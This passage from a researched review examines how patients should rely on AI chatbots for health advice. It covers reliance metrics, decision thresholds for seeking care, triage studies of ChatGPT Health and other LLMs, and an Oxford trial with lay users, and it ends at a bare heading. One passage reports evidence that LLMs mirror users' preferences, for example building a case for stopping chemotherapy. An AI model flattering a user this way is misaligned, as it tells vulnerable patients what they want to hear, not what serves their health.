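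The baseline is the score this ideal person would get by always following the better adviser, which is 80% here. The benchmark is the score she would get by also using everything she can see in each case. The appropriate reliance level is how often she would follow the AI when using that information.

The benchmark depends on how many of the AI's mistakes can be detected from the case details. If all of them can, the ideal person scores 90% and follows the AI in 80% of disagreements. If none can, the best she can do is follow the AI in every disagreement, and this definition counts that as appropriate reliance even in the 100 disagreements where the AI is wrong.

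Guo and colleagues then split the woman's shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. To separate the two, they calculate the best score anyone could get by following the AI as often as she does. They scale both losses by how much the ideal person gains from combining the advisers, but percentage points are enough to illustrate the idea.

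| | Details expose every AI error | Details expose nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best possible accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Best possible when following the AI in 62% of disagreements | 81% | 68.6% |
| The woman's accuracy | 67% | 67% |
| Reliance loss | 9 points | 11.4 points |
| Discrimination loss | 14 points | 1.6 points |

The same behaviour needs a different remedy in each column. In the first, she most needs help spotting the AI's errors. In the second, she has no way to tell which of the AI's answers are wrong, so she would gain most from learning that the AI is right 80% of the time and she is right 50%.

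Guo and colleagues applied this to an earlier experiment with questions from a law school admission test. The original researchers had suspected that over-reliance was why explanations didn't help. Participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal person would, but nearly all of their loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on, so telling them to trust it less would hardly have helped.

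The benchmark is this method's weak point. When every case is unique, as when patients describe symptoms in their own words, researchers can't observe how often the AI is right in identical cases. Guo and colleagues' main estimates are upper bounds, so the ideal person in their benchmark may have more insight than anyone could have. They reached the same conclusions with a cruder method that groups similar cases.

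The main advantage of Guo and colleagues' measure for medicine is that it can weight errors by how serious they are, which RAIR and RSR can't do. For example, it can give a missed emergency a hundred times the weight of a needless visit to the doctor.

### Bad luck and bad judgement

Appropriate reliance means following a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. This is a reasonable goal, but using it as a standard for judging people has an awkward consequence. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld (2023) point out in *In Search of Verifiability* that someone who sees the best doctor in the world and has an unlucky outcome would count as having relied inappropriately.

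Fok and Weld call reliance outcome-graded when it is judged by whether the AI turned out to be right. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate if a person follows the AI when, and only when, she should expect it to do better than she would. Suppose the AI is right 99.999% of the time and the person 60%. If she is unsure and follows the AI in the one case in 100,000 where it is wrong, her reliance is inappropriate by the outcome-graded standard but appropriate by the strategy-graded one. The strategy-graded standard is fairer to patients, because they have to decide before anyone knows the outcome.

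It leaves open what she should base her expectation on. Fok and Weld mention the AI's past performance, the features of the case, and the answer the AI gave. Experienced photographers rely on a camera's automatic exposure most of the time but override it in snow, because they know it will set the exposure wrong. Similarly, a patient who knew which kinds of questions a chatbot tends to get wrong could rely on it for most questions but not for those.

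### The argument for deference

Most patients don't know it, and so a patient might reason as follows:

1. The system is right more often than I am.
2. I cannot tell which of its answers are wrong.
3. I want the right answer.
4. So I should follow it.

In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) prove the arithmetic behind this for yes-or-no decisions. If an AI is right with probability p, and a person follows it in a share A of cases but can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, her expected accuracy is A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p). With an AI that is right 80% of the time, overriding one answer in ten lowers her expected accuracy from 80% to 74%. However carefully she thinks about each case, every additional override lowers it further unless she can tell which answers are wrong.

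The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends a similar view of human experts in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She argues that if someone has good reason to think an authority is more likely to be right than they are, the authority's belief should replace their own reasons on the matter rather than be added to them. Jennifer Lackey objects in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) that a person who has set aside all their own reasons has no way to notice when an authority says something outrageous. She would treat experts as advisers, whose word is evidence.

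Lackey is surely right that a patient should refuse to follow outrageous answers, such as a chatbot's recommendation to take fifty tablets at once. But the patient can tell that this answer is wrong, so the second premise is false and the argument doesn't apply. When the answers all look equally sensible to her, Zagzebski's view is harder to reject, and the other premises matter more.

The first premise is usually a claim about an average, and a true average can still mislead in a particular case. Von Felten and colleagues describe a breast screening test that detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of those screened have cancer, the test is right about 90% of the time. But of 1,000 women, it flags 8 of the 10 who have cancer and 99 of the 990 who don't, so a positive result is right only about 7% of the time. A woman who concludes that she must have cancer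 because the test is right 90% of the time has used the average for everyone screened instead of the average for women who test positive. She still needs the follow-up examination, but it will probably find no cancer.

Averages also hide differences between patients. A program trained on records from a dengue outbreak will diagnose dengue too often once the outbreak is over. Likewise, a chatbot could be excellent on common complaints and poor on rare ones, and its overall score would hardly show this because rare complaints make up few of the cases.

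A system's accuracy also depends on what the patient tells it, which a score on vignettes doesn't reflect. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) summarises research finding that LLMs rarely ask clarifying questions and tend to fill in missing information and commit to an answer. A patient therefore needs to know how often the system is right when someone like her describes the symptoms.

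The comparison also leaves out other sources of advice. The chatbot may well be right more often than the patient, which is a reason to prefer it to her own guess. But she could perhaps ring a nurse or walk to a pharmacy, and the comparison gives her no reason to prefer the chatbot to either of those.

The second premise is a matter of degree, because some explanations make an AI's answer easier to check than others. Fok and Weld compare two kinds. If an AI draws the path out of a maze, anyone can check it in seconds, even if finding the path would have taken an hour. If it labels a film review positive and highlights the words that influenced that label, the reader still has to judge the review themselves. In their survey of earlier experiments, explanations clearly helped people and AI together outperform either alone in only five studies, and in all five the explanations let people check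 the answer.

Some medical answers, like the maze, are easy to check. A user can compare a maximum dose with the leaflet in the packet, and she can see whether the chatbot got her age wrong or overlooked a drug she takes. The claim that a mole is harmless is harder to check. A list of reassuring features, such as an even colour and a smooth edge, helps only if she can judge those features herself, and a harmful mole may have them too. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that people also tend to examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion, and most people would like to agree that a mole is harmless.

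A layperson who can't check an answer may still be able to check its source. Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) suggests looking at an expert's track record, credentials and interests, and at whether other experts agree. He warns that agreement adds little if the experts aren't independent of one another. Asking a second chatbot may therefore be a poor way to test the first, because two models that learned from much the same text may share the same mistakes.

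The third premise assumes that there is a right answer. Rosalind McDougall, a bioethicist, questions this in *Computer Knows Best?* (2019), using the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked treatments for cancer patients. Any such ranking depends on a judgement about what treatment is for. Ranking by longest survival settles that question for the patient, who might prefer fewer months with less sickness. McDougall fears a return to paternalism, with the values fixed in software where neither doctor nor patient can see them. She wants "value-flexible" systems that work from the patient's own goals.

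A modern chatbot can do this more easily than Watson could, because a user can tell it what matters to her. But Cheng and colleagues point to evidence that LLMs mirror their users' preferences too much. A man who half wants to stop chemotherapy could say so and receive a well-argued case for stopping, when he needed someone to ask why he wanted to stop.

More ordinary questions also involve values. Whether a sore throat is worth a morning off work depends on how likely it is to be serious, which the system may estimate better than the patient can. It also depends on how much the morning matters to her and how much risk she will accept, and she is the authority on both. She could defer to the system on the probability and still make the decision herself.

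Over-reliance is also hard to measure when a question has no single right answer, because researchers cannot count how often people followed a wrong one. Cheng and colleagues instead look at what people ask for. They distinguish asking an LLM to decide from asking it for strategies to consider, and asking whether one did wrong from asking for other perspectives on what happened. They analysed 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people, covering personal questions of all kinds. The donors underestimated how often they had asked for judgements and decisions, and many were unhappy when they saw the result.

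### Choosing what to ask

The second premise holds more often in health than in most subjects. Researchers can calculate the RAIR and RSR of participants in an experiment because they know the correct answers, but patients have no answer key. Since many complaints clear up whatever the advice was, a patient can use a chatbot for years without finding out how often it was wrong, or may discover an error too late to learn from it.

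She may therefore have little chance of telling good answers from bad ones. But she can sometimes decide before asking that a question isn't one for the chatbot, just as the photographer switches off automatic exposure when it snows. This fits the second part of the definition of over-reliance, which is giving a system a decision it should not make, even if it gets that decision right.

A man who takes a blood thinner is due to have a tooth out. He can safely ask a chatbot what the drug does, because he can check the answer against the leaflet and a mistake would do little harm. Relying on the chatbot to decide whether to stop taking the drug before the appointment is riskier, because stopping could cause a stroke, continuing could cause heavy bleeding, and either answer would sound sensible to him. If he acts on the answer without checking it, nobody will catch a mistake in time. He can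 check with his dentist in a two-minute phone call.

Sorting questions in this way also takes some medical knowledge. The man knows that blood thinners are serious because someone warned him when he started taking them. The student has had no such warning about her headache. If she doesn't know that its sudden onset makes it dangerous, it will seem like the kind of small question people ask a chatbot.

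## Deciding whether to seek care on an AI's answer

For someone deciding whether to see a doctor, a small chance of serious illness can outweigh a large chance of a wasted trip. Decision theory gives a simple rule for how small the chance of serious illness must be for staying at home to make sense.

### When reassurance is enough

Let C be the cost of a needless visit, including money, time and worry, and let H be the harm of staying at home when seriously ill. If the probability of serious illness is p, going wastes C with probability 1 − p, while staying does harm H with probability p. Going is therefore the better choice when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

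p > C ÷ (C + H)

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to triage by LLMs. If missing an emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, a patient should seek care whenever the probability of an emergency is above one in eleven. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

Suppose 1,000 people have the same stomach pain, and 50 of them (5%) are seriously ill. If a 1% chance of serious illness is enough to justify seeing a doctor, then without more information all 1,000 should go. They should still go if a chatbot tells them to, so only a reassuring answer can change what they should do.

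Suppose the chatbot tells 665 of the 950 people who aren't seriously ill (70%) to stay at home. The table compares a version that catches 90% of the serious cases with one that catches 48%, the share of emergencies that ChatGPT Health caught in a January 2026 test.

| | Catches 90% | Catches 48% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seriously ill people told to stay at home | 5 | 26 |
| Other people told to stay at home | 665 | 665 |
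| Risk for someone told to stay at home | 0.75% | 3.8% |
| Total cost if everyone follows the advice | 780C | 2,859C |
| Overall accuracy | 71% | 69% |

A person whom the better version tells to stay at home has a risk below 1%, so staying is reasonable. If the weaker version tells her to stay, her risk is still 3.8%, and she should see a doctor despite the answer. If all 1,000 people ignored the chatbot and saw a doctor, the total cost would be 950C. That total would be slightly lower if they all followed the better version, and three times as high if they all followed the weaker one.

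In this example the chatbot has to catch about 87% of serious cases before its reassurance brings the risk below 1%. Overall accuracy shows almost nothing about whether it does. Because 95% of the people aren't seriously ill, a program that told everybody to stay at home would be 95% accurate, and the two versions of the chatbot, which handle those people identically, are only two points apart.

A model can give most users acceptable advice and still fail those who need urgent care. Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, gave Japanese vignettes to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Its advice was acceptable in every mild and intermediate case, but not urgent enough in almost all cases with warning signs. For a sudden severe headache that got worse with movement, it most often advised self-care. If 5% of users had such warning signs, its advice would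 still have been acceptable about 95% of the time. The result is a poor guide to current chatbots, because the model was already old and Harada had told it to answer as a layperson would.

The threshold also depends on the person. If a visit costs someone four times as much, perhaps because she has no insurance and would lose a day's pay, her threshold rises to 3.9%, and even the weaker chatbot's reassurance is just good enough. She may be right to stay at home when a richer neighbour with the same pain should go, even though the illness would be just as dangerous for her.

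The starting risk matters as much. If it is 10% for the student with the sudden headache, her risk would still be 1.6% after the version that catches 90% of serious cases told her to stay at home. She should therefore call an ambulance whatever the AI answers.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

The 48% comes from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Medicine*. The researchers wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One gave only the symptoms and medical history, while the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. Three doctors independently used published guidelines to decide how urgent each of the 60 versions was, and they agreed closely. They accepted only one level of urgency for half the versions, while the other half were "edge cases" in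 which two neighbouring levels were reasonable.

Each vignette had 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race (Black or white) and gender (man or woman), whether the message included a friend's or relative's opinion of the symptoms, and whether it mentioned an obstacle to care, such as lack of transport. The team collected the resulting 960 answers between 9 and 11 January, days after the product's launch. Their prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first.

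The results for the vignettes with one accepted level were:

| Correct level | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

In all 33 answers that under-triaged an emergency, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It over-triaged 83 of the 128 non-urgent cases, mostly by one level, and sent none to the emergency department.

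ChatGPT Health over-triaged 34% of the non-urgent cases when the vignette included test results and 95% when it didn't. For example, it advised a young man with a sore throat to see a doctor in 13 of 16 answers when he described only his symptoms, but in none when the vignette included a negative strep test. Few people have such results at home, so the higher rate is probably closer to what an ordinary user would get.

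The emergencies covered only two illnesses: a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* shows that asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health often listed the warning signs of respiratory failure but discounted them because the patient could still speak in full sentences. The other five errors were in ketoacidosis, all in the version with laboratory results, where the chatbot treated some of the normal values as reassuring.

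Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested ChatGPT Health on four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. It sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers. With these included, it under-triaged 33 of 192 emergency answers, or 17%. One of the journal's reviewers made a similar point in the *Peer Review File* (2026). The reviewer added that the 16 variants mostly had little effect on the answers, so the product hadn't really faced 960 separate tests.

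The 52% and 17% figures both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose, so neither estimates how often ChatGPT Health would miss an emergency in real life. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), an announcement by Mount Sinai, the hospital system where the study took place, reports that the tool under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care but generally handled clear-cut emergencies correctly. These results have very different implications for a reader with asthma and a reader who may be having a stroke.

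In the edge cases, a comment from a friend or relative raised the share of answers that moved to a different level of urgency from 3.3% to 13.3%. The study's abstract describes these comments as playing the symptoms down, but according to its methods some raised a false alarm instead, which may be why only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. Nearly all of the answers that shifted after a comment were still medically acceptable. In the clear cases, a comment had no significant effect, and under-triage was slightly lower with one (13%) than without (18%).

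Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect either, though the study was too small to rule out differences that would matter to patients.

ChatGPT Health also responded inconsistently to suicide risk. A banner with a crisis line number appeared in all 16 answers to one patient with suicidal thoughts, but in none after the researchers added normal laboratory results to his message, although such results are no reason to withhold the number. The researchers tested seven such scenarios in two versions each, and the banner appeared at least once for only 4 of the 14 versions. Users have no way to predict whether they will see it.

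Mount Sinai passed on the researchers' advice to seek care directly for symptoms such as chest pain or shortness of breath rather than rely only on a chatbot. This advice fits the threshold rule, because the risk with such symptoms can start too high for a chatbot's reassurance to bring it below 1%.

### The dispute over the 52%

People don't usually ask a chatbot to answer with one letter and forbid it to ask questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of the error came from this format. The researchers, based in Australia, couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in their region, so they used other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

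Their first experiment seemed to show that the format was to blame. They wrote 17 scenarios of their own and gave them to five models, which were right 64% of the time with the restrictive prompt and 70% with messages in a patient's style. The contrast was greatest for asthma. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 answers, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three recommended it in all 25 answers when they could answer freely, and two Claude models did so in both formats.

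In an earlier version of their paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues concluded from this that natural conversation corrects poor triage. After running a closer replication, they no longer claimed that this holds in general. They gave the 60 original vignettes, without the friends' comments and the obstacles to care, to six models in four formats. A doctor checked that the versions in patients' language kept the same facts and urgency. Two LLMs sorted the free-text answers into the original four levels.

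| Format | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original prompt, answer by letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's wording, answer by letter | 84.4% | 21% |

This time free text did slightly worse than the original prompt. The formats differed by only a few points over all 60 vignettes, but on the four emergency vignettes, the source of the 52% figure, under-triage ranged from 17% to 50% across formats.

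All the free-text errors on those four were recommendations that the LLM judges classed as "within 24–48 hours", but many of the answers were more urgent than that. When a patient described the symptoms of ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told him to check his glucose and ketones at once, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't check. The judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions attached to it, so they often counted this advice as under-triage.

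In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on information the model didn't have. Such an answer adds a third option to the threshold rule's choice between going and staying, which is to get the missing information first. A two-minute glucose test, for example, costs far less than a visit and can move the risk well above or below the threshold. But this helps only if the patient does the test and acts on the result. A patient who remembers only "see someone today" and books the last appointment of the afternoon is no better off than if they had received the less urgent advice. Tests without human users can't show how many people would do that.

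The 52% figure therefore can't be used as a general rate at which chatbots miss emergencies. Even for ChatGPT Health, it depends on two illnesses and one unusual way of asking. In the original data, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes that had no added comments or obstacles.

The asthma finding held up better in the replication. When the patient reported only symptoms, the six models recommended the emergency department in a minority of answers in every format, including 4 of 12 with the original prompt and none of 12 with the patient's wording and a free answer. The three doctors in the original study, who followed asthma guidelines, thought the emergency department was the only defensible choice for this patient. The doctor who audited the replication disagreed. But if doctors disagree about whether a patient is in danger, the risk is unlikely to be below 1%,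 so the patient has good reason to go.

The replication also adds to the evidence on the effect of friends' comments. For the ketoacidosis case without test results, Claude Opus 4.6, given the original prompt, recommended the emergency department in 8 of 8 answers without a friend's comment but in only 1 of 8 with one. GPT-5.2 recommended it in all 16 answers, with or without the comment. This is only one vignette, but it describes a clear emergency, and the original study had found no significant effect of comments in clear emergencies.

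Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that the format changes the measured error, but not why. The models wrote new answers for each format, so the advice itself may have changed as well as how it was scored. The researchers also never let the models ask a question and receive a reply, as would happen in a real conversation. They call a test with scripted replies the most important missing experiment in this field.

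### Estimating the risk and choosing the threshold

A chatbot can under-triage because it underestimates the risk, or because it estimates the risk correctly but its threshold for recommending hospital care is too high. Yamin and colleagues, who work at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, tried to separate these causes using Ramaswamy and colleagues' vignettes. They asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, separately, what the patient should do. They used the two sets of answers to work out how the model was weighing missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals.

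All the models tested were good at ranking patients by risk. If shown a random emergency and a random non-emergency, they would rate the emergency as the more likely of the two to be an emergency at least 95% of the time. The models differed much more in how likely an emergency had to be before they sent the patient to hospital. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94–100% of the emergencies and sent 12–28% of the other patients to hospital unnecessarily. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients unnecessarily.

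Yamin and colleagues then told the models in plain words how to weigh errors, for example that missing an emergency is ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral. With these instructions, the share of emergencies caught by GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly ran ChatGPT Health, rose by roughly 50% without more unnecessary referrals. More capable models generally followed such instructions, though Claude models adjusted less than they were told to, and some smaller models hardly changed when they weren't using step-by-step reasoning.

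This suggests that much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage came from an unstated preference for avoiding referrals. That preference can't be the whole explanation, because the product caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same rate of false alarms. The researchers also couldn't test the January product, which is no longer available. And since their main analysis used the same two emergency illnesses, a catch rate of 94–100% is little evidence about other emergencies.

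A user can't reliably apply the threshold rule by asking a chatbot for the probability that she is seriously ill and seeking care if it is above 1%. Yamin and colleagues found that most models were poorly calibrated, meaning that a stated 1% doesn't correspond to a real risk of 1%. A hospital can correct for this by choosing a cut-off from cases that its own doctors have reviewed, but a person at home can't. She could still tell the chatbot that she would much rather make a wasted trip than miss something serious, because without that instruction it applies a threshold that she didn't choose and can't see.

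### Newer models and missing facts

Most of these vignettes include everything the model needs. Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026), in *CARE-Bench*, built a test in which patients reveal their symptoms in up to three steps, so that the right response is sometimes to ask for more information. They ran 11 models on 269 such steps. With no special instructions, five of the models had these error rates:

| Model | Urgent cases missed | False alarms | Risk left if 5% are urgent |
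| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 5.9% | 20.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7% | 18.3% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.6% | 10.1% | 1.1% |
| Gemini Pro | 45.1% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 86.3% | 1.8% | 4.4% |

The last column applies the earlier calculation to each model's error rates. It gives the risk for someone whose answer doesn't recommend urgent care. That answer could still be a question or a recommendation to book an ordinary appointment. With HuatuoGPT-o1, a model built for medicine, such an answer lowers a 5% risk only to 4.4%. The cheap Gemini Flash Lite leaves the lowest risk of the five, but it does so by raising many false alarms.

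A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented didn't reliably reduce missed urgent cases. GPT-5.5 missed fewer with the instruction (9.8%), but Gemini Flash Lite missed 19.6%, more than three times its rate without it. These percentages come from only 51 urgent steps, and the researchers used GPT-5.5 to help write the cases and to classify the answers, so small differences between models mean little.

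The models did worst when they had too little information. In those cases they should have requested more, but did so only 19% of the time without the instruction and 34% with it. More often they recommended a non-urgent visit to a doctor, so a patient may never mention a symptom that would have changed the recommendation.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports better results from a test of 150 answers per model to questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of cases and over-triaged 5.3%, compared with 9.3% and 6.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13.3% and 7.3% for Grok 4.1. Among the 50 high-risk cases, under-triage rose to 8%, 16% and 22% respectively, so here too the overall rate makes a model look safer than it is for the people in most danger.

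How patients write can also change the advice they get. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewrote cases to change the patient's gender or tone and compared five LLMs with practising doctors. On the original cases, GPT-4o was about 92% accurate and the doctors 91%, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell by ten percentage points when the patient used more emotional or colloquial language. The models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did. All five models are old, so the size of these effects may differ in newer ones.

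In an emergency department study, six AI models judged urgency much less accurately when information arrived piece by piece than when they had completed records. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, gave the models growing portions of conversations between nurses and patients. They measured agreement with the correct urgency on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The best model scored 0.30, while three clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.93.

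*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that no system should triage patients without a clinician until it has passed tests that include hidden facts, patients who play down their symptoms, and scoring that treats a missed emergency as worse than a needless visit. This requirement seems reasonable for any product people use to decide whether to stay at home.

### Systems that follow triage guidelines

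Nurses who triage by telephone choose a guideline for the caller's complaint and work through its questions, starting with signs of the most urgent danger. The first "yes" determines the level of care. In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) built a system that makes an LLM do the same. The model picks one of 314 guidelines and answers its questions from a written note about the call. A fixed rule then turns those answers into a recommendation.

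They tested it on 566 scenarios, all with GPT-5.2 as the underlying model:

| Method | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone | 47% | 10% | 44% |
| Model with web search | 50% | 11% | 39% |
| Model reads the guideline and decides | 90% | 5% | 4% |
| Model answers the questions and a rule decides | 95% | 4% | 2% |

Most of the improvement came from giving the model the right guideline. On 50 of the scenarios, the full system was correct 98% of the time, compared with 94% for a panel of five expert nurses.

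But the company that owns the guidelines also wrote the scenarios, each to test a particular guideline question. Janiszewski and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular. On two sets of vignettes from other researchers, the system's accuracy fell to 41% and 58%. Clinical experts judged that these vignettes left out details needed to apply the guidelines, so a nurse would have had to ask for them.

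Adding rules can also make a model less safe. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) compared an LLM given only a prompt with one also given triage rules, using 10,030 emergency department cases from hospital records. The version with rules under-triaged 29.8% of cases, compared with 13.1% for the version without them, while over-triage hardly changed (27.4% with rules and 29.5% without). For sudden neurological complaints, adding the rules raised under-triage from 26% to 58% of cases.

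The version with rules was more consistent. In a separate set of 40 vignettes, it gave each one the same urgency level in all 20 runs, but consistency doesn't help a patient if the level is wrong. The two studies used different rules and cases, so they don't contradict each other. But they show that a buyer can't tell whether a product is safe just from knowing that it follows clinical rules.

Janiszewski and colleagues' system also treats anything missing from the note as absent. This can work when a nurse has already questioned the caller and written down the answers, but it could be dangerous for someone typing alone at home. If the student writes only that her head is killing her, the system will answer "no" to the guideline's question about whether the pain came on suddenly. The researchers are developing a version that can record an answer as unknown and then ask the caller or pass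 the case to a nurse.

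## How patients take up or reject what an AI tells them

A triage system can use only the symptoms a person reports, and its advice helps only if that person notices, believes and acts on it. Tests that give a model complete vignettes skip all these steps. Researchers at the University of Oxford studied these steps by asking members of the public to work through medical scenarios with a chatbot.

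### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in Britain between August and October 2024 for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised each one until they agreed on the right course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the agreed answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

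The scenarios ranged from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung. In one, which was nearly the same as the student's case, a 20-year-old at university suddenly gets a severe headache while at the cinema with friends. Every scenario included details that didn't matter, so participants had to work out what to mention.

Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used an LLM: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Participants worked through up to two scenarios each, until every group had given 600 answers. For each scenario, they chose a disposition and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The conditions they named counted as correct if at least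 one was on the doctors' list, even if others were wrong.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right disposition in 56.3%.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one when talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
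| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right disposition | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the LLM users. If a third of the LLM users named one, for example, about 47% of the control group would have. The control group was also more likely to name the dangerous conditions on the doctors' list.

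The groups did not differ significantly in their accuracy on dispositions. Overall, participants were right 43% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among the five options. Every group tended to choose too little care.

In this trial, the three chatbots were no better than people's usual sources for deciding where to go for care, and worse for working out what might be wrong. Because the control group could look things up, the trial can't show whether a chatbot is better than no help at all.

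### Where the right answers were lost

GPT-4o named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when it read the scenario itself. In conversations with participants it did so about 66% of the time, and fewer than 35% of participants wrote one down. Out of every 100 cases, about 29 right answers were lost before the model replied, and at least 31 more between its reply and the participant's final answer.

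To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, either in reply to the model's questions or unprompted, but the other nine never did. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

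Two participants assigned the headache scenario told GPT-4o they had a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one added that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues present this pair as an example of inconsistent answers to similar messages. The messages differed in how the pain started, the fact that matters most for a haemorrhage, so a different answer isn't surprising. But the advice to lie down was bad even without that fact, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, which was on the doctors' list for this scenario. GPT-4o should have either asked how the pain started or treated the missing fact as a reason for caution.

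The models also made mistakes. In two transcripts, a model gave the right answer at first and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more details. In two others, a model focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number to a participant in Britain.

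It is harder to explain why participants left out relevant conditions that the model had mentioned. At most about half of the participants who saw GPT-4o mention a relevant condition wrote one down, and the share may be lower because some participants may have named conditions that GPT-4o never mentioned. Command R+ mentioned relevant conditions more often than the other two models, yet its users named the fewest on average.

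Part of the problem was that the models gave participants several conditions to choose from. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were right, hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. A doctor who reads "tension headache, migraine or subarachnoid haemorrhage" knows to rule out the haemorrhage first, but a layperson may see three equal options and choose the one she has heard of.

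Participants sometimes corrected the model. In a kidney stone scenario, Llama 3 initially misread the symptoms, but the participant redirected the conversation and reached the right conclusion. Another participant deliberately withheld some information, then used it to test the model's suggestions. This is a clever check, but it could be dangerous if the withheld information includes the urgent symptom.

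### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Medical LLMs are usually evaluated on exam questions. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a standard set of medical licensing exam questions. The models mostly scored above the usual pass mark of 60%. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions for a scenario, but fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

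Like a vignette, an exam question supplies the relevant facts, so it doesn't test whether people know what to mention.

Simulated patients, which seem closer to real life, did clearly better than the human participants. The researchers told GPT-4o to act as a patient without medical knowledge and to consult one of the three models. Over 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time.

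The simulated patients also varied far less than the human participants. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right disposition either in all ten attempts or in none. Their scores predicted the human scores only weakly for dispositions and not at all for conditions. One likely reason is that a model with the scenario in its prompt passes on more of the facts than a person does. Another is that one model playing every patient can't reproduce the differences between people.

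This also limits the test with scripted replies that Fraile Navarro and colleagues called for. That test could show whether a chatbot asks the right questions, but testing whether people answer those questions and follow the advice would require real users.

### Whether newer models would do better

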